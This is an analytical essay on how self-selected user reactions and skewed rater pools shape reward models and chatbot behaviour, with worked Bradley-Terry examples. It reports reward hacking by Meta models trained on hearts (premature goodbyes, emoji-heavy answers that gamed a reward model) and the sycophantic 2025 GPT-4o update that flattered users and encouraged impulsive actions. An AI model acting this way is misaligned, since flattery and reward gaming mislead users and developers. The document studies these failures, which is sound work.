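People who give a thumbs-up in a chat product are self-selected, like people who report potholes. Their reactions can reach the training data only if they use the product, the company is allowed to train on their chats, and they choose to react to an answer, and each of these conditions excludes some people. There is good public data on who uses chatbots but much less on who reacts to answers.

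### Who uses chatbots

About half of American adults (49%) used chatbots in February 2026, according to a survey by the polling organisation Pew Research Center (2026). ChatGPT was the most popular, with 44% of adults, ahead of Gemini with 24% and Meta AI with 14%. Age makes a big difference, as the figures for ChatGPT in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) show:

| Year | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
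|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| 2026 | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

In 2023, the youngest group was about eight times as likely as the oldest to have used ChatGPT. By 2026 it was about three times as likely, but the gap had grown from 29 percentage points to 42. The question also changed slightly, from whether people had ever used ChatGPT to whether they ever use it. Civic reporting can skew older instead, as it did on FixMyStreet, where users had a mean age of 55.

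ChatGPT use also rises with education. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of Americans with a bachelor's or postgraduate degree had used it, compared with 33% of those with some college and 18% of those with a high school education or less.

Many people who don't use chatbots have reasons that could also affect what they want from one. In the 2026 survey, 54% of non-users named concern about their personal information as a major reason, and 45% named distrust of chatbots' accuracy. People who worry about accuracy might well reward an answer that admits uncertainty, but non-users don't rate answers. For 29%, a major reason was not knowing how to use a chatbot, which reflects the digital divide in skills.

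More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that most early users were men. But OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people with typically feminine names now account for most usage, although typically masculine names still dominate in some countries, such as Pakistan and Bangladesh. More than half of active users mainly write in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic.

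Use still varies by age and country. People under 35 sent the largest share of messages in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). In messages per person, Austria ranked 11th, Brazil 42nd and Tanzania 96th, though the ranks don't measure the size of the gaps. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* breaks use down by country, self-reported age and first name, but not by education, and includes no data on reactions.

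Even among users, some people have far more chances to react than others. A third of American chatbot users open one several times a day or more, while 31% do so less often than several times a week. Someone who asks three questions a day has 21 chances a week to leave a thumbs-up, compared with one for someone who asks a single question a week.

### Few of them click

Users can also keep their chats out of training. OpenAI's usage statistics exclude people who have opted out of training and anyone whose declared age is under 18, but OpenAI (2026) does not say how many people this removes. Those who opt out probably care more about privacy than other users, so a model trained without their reactions may learn little about how they want it to handle personal questions.

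Few of the people who remain react to answers. Meta AI users have to press and hold a message and then pick the symbol to leave a heart, and only about 0.1% of messages get one. Thumbs are more common in Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, but still rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks of use by 372 Cider Chat users, who rated about 200 of their roughly 36,000 turns with the assistant, or 0.6%.

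The ratings came from about 120 conversations. Even if each conversation was with a different user, about 250 of the 372 users, or two thirds, didn't rate a single answer in nine weeks.

Han and colleagues do not report how many people left the hearts in their data, so readers cannot tell whether a few enthusiasts left most of them, as happens with reports on FixMyStreet.

How a developer collects feedback also affects whether it is positive or negative. A heart can only be positive, while written reactions are mostly complaints. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two public collections of chats and found that users' follow-up messages often contained negative feedback but rarely positive feedback. A developer who counts hearts could therefore get quite a different impression of the same model than one who reads follow-up messages.

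### Hearts for companionship and goodbyes

Hearts in Meta AI cluster in a few kinds of conversation: those in which people bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or get help with personal writing. Users often leave one to end a chat on a warm note. These are not the most common reasons to use a chatbot. Among American users, 86% search for information with one, while 20% seek emotional support or advice and 8% companionship. (Those figures count people rather than messages and cover all chatbots, so they are only a rough guide to Meta's users.)

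Even a small share of conversations can supply most of the hearts. In this invented example, the overall rate is 0.1%, as in Meta AI:

| Type of chat | Messages | Chance of a heart | Hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | 10,000 | 0.55% | 55 |
| Everything else | 90,000 | 0.05% | 45 |

Companionship accounts for a tenth of the messages and more than half of the hearts.

Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million examples. Each consisted of an answer, up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, and a label showing whether the answer had received a heart. Only about 0.1% of answers receive one, so a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. The researchers therefore raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%, or 100,000 hearts, which would take about 100 million messages to collect at the natural rate. This gives the reward model more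 to learn from, but the hearts still come from the same kinds of people and chats.

The reward model became good at predicting hearts. Given one answer with a heart and one without, it scored the answer with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta had measured in how often real users gave hearts.

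The reward model was much worse at recognising other qualities of a good answer. It could barely distinguish factual answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals because people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot turns them down. The researchers tried to filter such examples out of the training data, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the problem.

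The researchers chose hearts partly because people who leave them tend to come back. New users whose share of answers with hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up. They adjusted for how much people used the chatbot that first day, but enthusiastic people may be more likely both to click and to return.

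They also tested whether it matters that a heart reaction doesn't compare one answer with another. They took Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which annotators had compared pairs of answers, and removed one answer from each pair. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only about 3% less accurate. That is reassuring, but an annotator had judged every pair, so the experiment didn't test what happens when most people don't react.

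### A warmer model that says goodbye

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot with rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, varying only the weight on hearts. The helpfulness reward was based on comparisons by paid annotators, while the hearts came from users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart rate among real users, compared with baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
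| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only gaps between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful, and the 16% figure makes a real loss look larger than it is. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gaps of 0.07 and 0.25 mean that a typical annotator would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52% of the time, and to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time.

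The models trained on hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers stayed about the same length. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat or companionship, roughly the same areas where hearts had already been common.

Both versions also tended to close the conversation, ending their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because users leave hearts at the end of a pleasant chat. The model learned to say goodbye even when there had been no such chat. In one example, a user greeted it and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version kept saying goodbye.

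This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted. Collecting more hearts would not have removed the link between hearts and goodbyes. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, but they did not test this.

### How certain are the gains?

Meta measured how often users gave hearts in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. Each version answered about a million prompts. At a baseline rate of 0.1%, the baseline would have received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version about 1,097 and the aggressive version about 1,280, so the moderate version's 9.7% gain would amount to about 97 hearts.

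Han and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time, but they treat every prompt as independent, as if a million different people had each sent one. The experiment assigned users, not prompts, to the versions, and a single user may send dozens of prompts and leave several hearts. If a few users who often leave hearts were assigned by chance to the moderate group, its rate would rise regardless of what the model wrote.

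For a rough check using the paper's figures, suppose everyone who left hearts left exactly two. The number of independent decisions would halve, and chance would produce a difference as large as 9.7% about 13% of the time, which researchers would not normally call significant. The 28% gain is much more secure and would remain significant until each person had left about nine hearts. An uneven distribution would weaken both results further. Meta could settle the question by comparing users instead of prompts.

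### Why another Meta team held back

A second team at Meta tried several kinds of user reaction and decided against training its chat model directly on them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained other models to predict whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes, leave a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback.

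One study found that users often wait for the final answer before reacting. If a chatbot first asks a sensible clarifying question, they tend not to give that question a thumbs-up. A reward model trained on these reactions learns to favour long answers over questions, which may also be why Meta's models trained on heart reactions asked fewer questions.

Users typically rate answers at the end of a conversation, when they and the chatbot are exchanging thanks and good wishes, so the reward model learns to favour flattery. It also gives too much weight to the mood of earlier turns, because a user who has enjoyed the chat may give a mediocre final answer a thumbs-up.

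The balance of positive and negative reactions also varies by type of use, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict clicks fairly well by identifying the type of chat, but this doesn't help it judge which of two answers to the same message is better.

Nie and colleagues give no figures for these four problems, but their account of friendly endings is convincing because Han and colleagues measured the same pattern in a different product.

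A failed update also influenced the decision. The team's reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on users' chats, but in only 43.7% on chats from internal testing. After release to real users, use per active user fell by 2.9%, and version 12 used far more emojis. The researchers concluded that it had learned to score well with the reward model instead of pleasing people. They do not show how much the predicted user reactions contributed to the failure, so it is weaker evidence against using them than the four problems are.

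The team still made some use of the reactions. To create training examples, it had models write several answers to a user's message and kept the best one. It chose mainly by a score based on annotators' preferences, but also used the predicted chance of a thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user would continue the conversation. In a small study, these two predictions had largely agreed with the annotators' preferences.

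The team also capped each character at 3% of the conversations and required at least 10% of the examples to come from the start of a chat. The main constraints listed in the paper don't include a cap for individual users.

Users' behaviour still affected which models Meta kept, because the team judged each new version by how much people used it. One of the team's two measures was average use among people who used the characters at all. A few very heavy users can raise this average, just as a few frequent callers can raise a neighbourhood's 311 rate.

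### The flattering update to ChatGPT

The best-known failure involving user reactions came in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, something was clearly wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

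The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were too geared towards pleasing users. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company was concerned about users' mental health and emotional dependence.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer post on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The thumbs data had probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

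OpenAI called this an early assessment. Neither post describes a version of the update without the thumbs data, so readers can't tell how much of the flattery that data caused. The company also said the data is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The checks before release failed partly because they relied on similar feedback. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product. The results were good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company had no test for sycophancy and chose to trust the users' response. If people rate flattering answers highly, they will reward flattery in training and approve of it again in the trial. Using New York's heating violations to check complaints was circular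 in a similar way.

Feedback from a more representative group of users might not have helped. If most people enjoy hearing that their plan is brilliant, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from every user would still favour flattery. Timing is a separate problem, because users react within moments, while the harm from an impulsive decision may take weeks to appear. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, though that is harder to measure.

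### Volunteers who vote

Voting sites fall between paid annotation and in-product feedback. On LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a public ranking of models.

| | Paid annotators | Voting sites | Hearts and thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a person takes part | The developer or vendor, and the person | The person | The person |
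| Whose prompts they judge | Often other people's | Their own | Their own |
| How many answers they compare | Two or more | Two | Usually one |
| Detailed instructions | Usually | No | No |
| Pay | Yes | No | No |

A vote is a preference label in the strict sense, and it avoids some of the ambiguity of a missing heart. Every visitor sees the same question, and voting for either answer takes the same effort. If a visitor leaves without voting, the site can ignore that comparison instead of counting it against both answers.

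But the visitors are still self-selected. Someone who follows the AI industry has more reason to visit a site for comparing language models than someone who wants a recipe. The voters therefore probably know more about AI than ordinary users do, and they may ask harder or stranger questions.

*Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations*, by sarin and Bao, argues that voters in such projects have less power than supporters imply when they sometimes describe the projects as making AI development more democratic. Voters mostly rate the quality of answers, in a form that suits AI companies, and have little say in how those companies use the results. They cannot discuss the question or object to it. Richer forms of participation would take more time and so extract more unpaid work, which sarin and Bao see as a dilemma. Their criticism would apply even if the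 voters perfectly matched the population.

### Complaints that find real faults

The case for user feedback is strongest where users point out mistakes. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* concluded that feedback in follow-up messages was too noisy to be a reliable learning signal. In its comparison, a reward model scored answers that a model had rewritten using a user's feedback lower than answers the model had written from scratch.

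The judge may be at fault. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had a language model insert four kinds of error into good answers to 500 difficult questions, on subjects such as programming and mathematics, which produced 2,000 faulty answers. One error removed a condition from a database command, so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. A large and a small model then tried to improve each answer, with and without a simulated user's explanation of how to fix it.

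The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. The table gives the share of faults that each model fixed, as judged by another language model:

| | Large model, no feedback | Large model, with feedback | Small model, no feedback | Small model, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | 86% | 96% | 49% | 81% |
| Real conversations | 70% | 89% | 26% | 53% |

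(For the small model and inserted errors, the paper's text gives 43% and 78% instead.)

A strong language model then compared the two answers, without seeing the feedback, in cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the fault. In the real conversations, it chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Otherwise it chose the faulty answer or called a tie. AI judges seem to favor improvements in style, and they are worse at spotting errors that a model of similar ability could not fix by itself. Developers who replace users with AI judges may therefore lose information about the mistakes their models cannot detect.

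The results for inserted errors are more reliable than those for real conversations. With inserted errors, the researchers knew what was wrong, and human checkers largely agreed with the automated verdicts on whether a model had fixed it (a kappa of 0.81). For real conversations, the kappa was 0.24. The real-conversation test also favoured feedback by design, because it measured whether an answer dealt with the user's complaint, and only one of the two models compared had seen that complaint. In both settings, the models used feedback to revise a single answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect similar benefits in training but did not test them.

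Written explanations are also much more informative than a thumbs-down. In a smaller test, the simulated user said only that the answer was wrong, which raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 90% for the large model and from 49% to 60% for the small one. So even a bare complaint helps when it is correct, but real users sometimes click thumbs-down on a correct answer they don't like.

Before they could use the real feedback, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had to separate complaints about faults in an answer from personal preferences. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, the original recipe was not wrong, and someone else may want meat. They used a language model to keep only feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it discarded just over half. A human reviewer checked a sample of its decisions and agreed with 86% of them.

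For the feedback that remains, it matters less whether the person who complains is typical, because a faulty command, like a fallen tree, is a problem for everybody. But who complains still affects which faults are found. The researchers used only English conversations, so they could not have found a mistake that the model makes only in Arabic, however many people it affects.

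## How does an imbalance among raters become a trait of the model?

Training usually exaggerates the split of opinion among raters, so an answer that wins two thirds of the labels can become the answer that nearly every user gets. If the raters differ from the users, most users may not want that answer.

### From 66% of labels to 99.9% of answers

Suppose users of a chat product ask for comments on their poems. Answer X is blunt and answer Y is gentle. Group A makes up 20% of users but supplies 60% of the labels, and its members prefer X 90% of the time. Group B makes up 80% of users, supplies 40% of the labels and prefers X 30% of the time.

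| | Group A | Group B | Overall support for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for X | 90% | 30% | |
| Share of labels | 60% | 40% | 66% |
| Share of users | 20% | 80% | 42% |

Suppose one group makes up 20% of users but supplies 60% of the preference labels, and 90% of that group prefers response X, compared with 30% of everyone else. X is then preferred in 66% of the labels (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3), but only 42% of users would choose it (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3).

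Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model best fits the labels when the gap between the scores of X and Y is the natural logarithm of the odds that a label favours X. Here that is ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66 in favour of X. (The match between this gap and the 0.66 share of labels is a coincidence.) If the labels matched the users' preferences, the gap would be ln(0.42/0.58), or about −0.32, and Y would score higher.

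Developers then train the language model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from its starting point. At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from one answer to the other gains nothing, so the reward minus the penalty must be the same for both. Solving for the probabilities gives

$$\frac{\pi(X \mid x)}{\pi(Y \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(X \mid x)}{\pi_0(Y \mid x)} \times e^{\left(r_\theta(x,X) - r_\theta(x,Y)\right)/\beta}$$

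As before, $\pi_0$ is the model at the start of this stage, $\pi$ is the model at the end, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent is about 6.63, so the trained model gives X about 760 times as often as Y, or 99.9% of the time. With representative labels, it would give X about 4% of the time.

A penalty of 0.1 is realistic, since Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1 in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They derive the same rule and show that, with an 80/20 split and a penalty of 0.1, the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

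### Why a modest majority takes over

The reward model gives the majority's preferred answer a higher score, and training then favors that answer instead of reproducing the split among raters. In the poem example, switching from an even mix of the two answers to always giving X raises the average reward by 0.33, half the gap between their scores. The penalty for this change is only 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, so training pushes the model to give X almost every time.

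Group A's share of the labels therefore works much like a switch:

| Group A's share of labels | Labels won by X | How often the model gives X |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as among users | 42% | 4% |
| 30% | 48% | 31% |
| 40% | 54% | 83% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 66% | 99.9% |

The model's behaviour switches when group A supplies a third of the labels. Near that point, a few extra raters change the behaviour a lot, but raising the group's share from 50% to 60% hardly affects it.

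The weaker the penalty, the more the model favors the majority's answer. If raters split 51/49, a penalty of 1 would reproduce the split exactly, a penalty of 0.1 would produce the majority's answer about 60% of the time, and a penalty of 0.01 about 98%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers the same split with no penalty, in which case the model gives only the majority's answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this "preference collapse".

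The penalty both keeps the model close to its starting point and keeps its answers varied. Slocum and colleagues propose controlling these two effects separately. Developers could then increase variety until the answers match the proportions in the labels, although quality was best at an intermediate setting. In the poem example, proportional training would give X 66% of the time. That removes the exaggeration but not the skew, since only 42% of users want X.

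The formula applies to a fully optimised model, and the result also depends on the starting model. If the starting model gave X only once in 1,000 answers, the skewed labels would raise X's share to about 43%, not 99.9%.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) measures how far training amplifies a planted bias. The researchers signed model answers with first names that signal gender and race, then simulated 60 annotators who on average favoured one kind of name by 1.0 on the Bradley-Terry scale. An annotator with that average bias picks the favoured name about 73% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. The researchers trained a model on these votes with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that skips the separate reward model. The model's probability of using the favoured kind of name rose from 50% to 96%, which is well above 73% but below the 99.99% or more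 that the formula predicts for a penalty of 0.1.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes can show how biased annotators are relative to each other, but not how biased they are as a group. If all of them favour signed answers of one kind, their votes look the same as they would if those answers were really better. A street with no pothole reports poses the same kind of identification problem.

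### What pooling hides

In the poem example, the reward model's input doesn't include which group a label came from. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgment but is missing from that input. They prove that a reward model trained on such pooled labels ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of being preferred to another. The proof assumes unlimited labels, randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer.

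The Borda count picks the majority's choice when there are two answers, but it can overrule a majority when there are three. For example, a balanced answer wins if 60% of raters rank a blunt answer first, the balanced one second and a gentle one last, while the other 40% rank the balanced answer first, the gentle one second and the blunt one last.

| Answer | Against blunt | Against balanced | Against gentle | Average |
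|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Gentle | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The balanced answer gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the blunt one. That may be a sensible compromise, but the blunt answer would have won if the developer had never shown raters the gentle one, which nobody ranks first. The 60% could also make the blunt answer win by pretending to like the balanced one least.

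Pooling feedback also hides how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly helps most users but badly hurts those who need the money.

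Suppose, using invented numbers, that mentioning the grant is worth ten points to one student in five and wastes time worth one point to each of the others. Mentioning it would benefit students by 1.2 points on average, but answers that do so would lose 80% of the comparisons. After training with a penalty of 0.1, the chatbot would mention the grant in about one in a million answers. This happens because a label from a student who can't afford college counts as much as one from a student who is slightly bored. Aircraft noise complaints have the opposite problem, because someone who cares enough can complain 80 times a day.

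Representative labels might not help here, because low-income students may also be a minority of all students. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, because it would favour whoever holds the most extreme views.

The researchers found evidence of hidden context in Anthropic's data, where some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so for 3.7%, and one trained on both sets did so for 25.1%. The raters differed in their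 instructions, not their backgrounds, but the results show that the mix of labels can change what a real reward model favours.

### When a skew does no harm

If both groups prefer X 70% of the time, it makes no difference who supplies the labels. A skew also has almost no effect when the groups prefer X at different rates, as long as a majority of each prefers it. If 90% of group A and 60% of group B prefer X, it wins 78% of the skewed labels and 66% of the representative ones, but strong optimisation leads the model to give X more than 99.8% of the time in both cases. The same optimisation makes a skew very harmful when the groups' majorities differ.

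A skew also does much less harm if the model can tell what kind of user it is serving, for example because the user asks for blunt comments. Each group's labels then determine the answers for that group, and having fewer labels from group B makes the estimate of its preferences less precise but does not bias it. The table shows how often users in the poem example would get the answer they prefer:

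| | Group A | Group B | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed labels, one model for everyone | 90% | 30% | 42% |
| Representative labels, one model for everyone | 13% | 68% | 57% |
| A model that knows the user's group | 90% | 70% | 74% |

Representative labels help most users, but group A then gets the answer it prefers only 13% of the time. These labels change which majority wins without protecting the minority any better.

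In the third harmless case, answers can be right or wrong and the over-represented group judges them better. Suppose X is now the correct answer to a question about wiring, group A consists of electricians, and the percentages stay the same. A model trained on the skewed labels is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained on representative labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes an "evidence" model of annotation, in which developers treat labels as evidence about the right answer and should choose annotators for their expertise. It places Anthropic's early work in this category because the company chose workers for the quality of their conversations with the model.

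Exaggerating a majority is useful when raters disagree because they make random mistakes. If each rater has a 66% chance of spotting the correct answer, a model that follows the majority almost every time will be right far more often than any single rater. Slocum and colleagues suggest this is one reason proportional training did not give the best results. So it can make sense to exaggerate a 66% majority when the other 34% of labels are errors, but to preserve the split when they reflect other people's tastes.

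### How well reward models match different groups

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of groups. The researchers tested nine publicly available reward models on the ratings in the PRISM dataset. For each pair of answers, they checked whether the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the participant had rated higher. They then calculated how often this happened in each group, and measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

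| Characteristic | Gap across the nine models, in percentage points | People in the smallest group | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 3 | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 8 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 43 | 8 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 95 | 8 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 20 | 4 |

The gaps for religion look largest but are the least reliable. PRISM has three Sikh participants, five Hindus and six followers of folk religions, compared with 711 non-religious people. A few unusual raters can make a tiny group the best or worst matched, and a comparison of only those two extremes is especially sensitive to this. The differences by location are more convincing because every group has at least 43 people. But the significance tests use the number of comparisons rather than the number of people, and each person supplied many comparisons, so the tests probably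 overstate the certainty.

In a second test, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group might, and scored the answers with a reward model. The non-religious answers scored −6.33 on average, Christian ones −6.94, Muslim ones −7.08 and Buddhist ones −7.23. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the 0.9 gap between the non-religious and Buddhist answers means that a judge would choose the non-religious one about 71% of the time. This test is weaker evidence about real people, because it depends on how accurately GPT-4o imitates each group.

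Li and colleagues suggest that these gaps arise because some groups supply more of the labels, but they could not test this because the training data doesn't show who the labelers were. Their closest test compared two reward models built on the same language model with different preference data. The gap by location was 8.1 points for one and 5.1 for the other. The preference data therefore probably affects the gap, though the two datasets may differ in many ways besides who labeled them.

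They also tried to repair two reward models with a method called FaRM, which trains the reward model to give equal scores to paired answers written from the viewpoints of different groups, with a penalty for changing the model too much. The average gap across all characteristics fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for the other, but the models lost between 3 and 11 points on standard tests of chat, safety and reasoning. Some loss is hard to avoid, because a reward model could treat all groups equally by giving every answer the same score, but it then couldn't tell good answers from bad ones.

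A reward model that better matches people's preferences may not produce a language model that does. *PEBS* (2026) cites correlations of only 0.08 to 0.31 between the accuracy of reward models and that of the language models trained with them, on a benchmark of personal preferences. Researchers therefore have to change the raters and test the language model itself to see whether a skew reaches users.

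### Training on different people

Ali and colleagues split their American and German raters into groups and trained separate models on feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants, using equal amounts of data from each side. They repeated every comparison on seven language models and used GPT-4o-mini to score the answers. Models trained on women's feedback gave answers that were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those from models trained on men's feedback. Training on liberals' feedback raised scores for emotional awareness by about 5 points compared with training on conservatives' feedback, and the gap was about the same between white and Black participants, with white participants' feedback producing the higher scores.

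These differences are statistically significant but small, given that all the raters changed. In the poem example, changing only some of the raters moved the model from 4% to 99.9%. The differences here are probably small because the groups' majorities agreed about most answers, which fits the weak links between demographics and ratings in the same study.

How the researchers handled disagreement among raters mattered more. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 24 points compared with no training, while training on the majority's verdict reduced it by 16. Training only on answers that all raters agreed on reduced it by 4, though this also leaves less data.

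*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) varied the size of a minority group in a controlled test with film reviews. As the minority's share of the data fell from 20% to 1%, its satisfaction with the model's output fell by 12% under MaxMin-RLHF, a method meant to protect the worst-served group. Satisfaction fell by about 6% under the paper's own method, which also learns from what the groups have in common.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) ran the most direct test of a representative panel in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They drew a panel of 145 people by lottery from 1,394 PRISM participants, with quotas to match American adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. They trained some Llama models on the panel's preferences and others on those of all 1,394 participants, then asked each model 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans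 had helped to write. GPT-5.2 ranked the answers.

For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the version trained on the panel's labels beat the version trained on everyone's labels in 61.8% of comparisons. A third version used everyone's labels but gave more weight to people the lottery was more likely to choose. It beat the unweighted version in only 52.0% of comparisons.

That difference is puzzling if the panel succeeded because it was representative, since the weighting is meant to approximate the average of all the panels the lottery could draw. Perhaps this panel happened to suit the test. Also, only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States, fewer than the quotas suggest.

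Repetition may also explain why the panel's model came first. Every version got the same number of training steps, but the panel supplied only a tenth of the data, so its model was trained on each comparison about 20 times instead of twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the panel's model with fewer steps and it still came first, which makes this explanation less likely. They did not include a model trained on feedback from 145 people chosen at random, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the quotas.

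## Where does the comparison with civic reporting fail?

Sana and colleagues could draw a panel by lottery because they had a list of people to draw from, whereas a city has to rely on whoever calls about a pothole. Civic reporting shows that people who send information unasked often differ from those who don't, and that an institution acting on that information may serve the senders better. Paid annotation differs from civic reporting in several ways, but only some of them make this lesson less relevant.

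### The buyer sets the entry rules

In Boston, concern for the neighbourhood predicted who reported public problems. Annotators don't need that concern, but they have to meet a buyer's conditions and accept its wage. For example, in *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023), a study of how sentences relate to each other, workers on Prolific had to be native English speakers with at least an undergraduate degree, living in Britain, Ireland, the United States or Canada. Only those who then got at least half of a trial task right could continue.

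Such rules can skew a pool more sharply than reluctance to call 311 does. Poor districts in Houston still send some reports, though fewer, whereas people without a degree could not contribute any labels to this study. The skew is at least easier to see if the buyer publishes its rules. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), which proposes questions for documenting such choices, calls picking the pool a "highly consequential decision" because annotators from different communities can label the same material very differently.

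Vendors also affect who does the work. Lambert says vendors are short of workers and favour customers with large budgets or famous names, and that buyers must book annotators for mathematics and coding weeks ahead. The lesson about motivation from civic reporting therefore applies poorly to RLHF, but the people who give feedback may still be unusual.

### An assigned question gets an answer

An annotator receives two answers and has to compare them, often on a scale with an even number of points, which rules out ties. So the developer doesn't have the city's problem of guessing what it means when no one on a street files a report.

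Requiring everyone to choose can change the result. Suppose 10 out of 100 people love answer X and the other 90 slightly prefer answer Y. If half of the enthusiasts and 1% of the others click a button to show their preference, X gets five clicks and Y gets about one. If all 100 have to choose, Y wins by 90 to 10. This reverses the lesson from civic reporting, because people with mild preferences, who would rarely have reacted on their own, decide the outcome.

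But people without an opinion also have to answer, which is the problem Ghafouri and colleagues raised. If 40% of annotators choose at random and 90% of the rest prefer X, X gets 74% of the labels instead of 90%. Random answers make a majority look smaller but don't overturn it. A shared habit is more dangerous because it can overturn the majority. If half of the annotators have no opinion and pick the longer answer, that answer wins 55% of the labels, even when 90% of those with an opinion prefer the shorter one.

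### Whose opinion does a label record?

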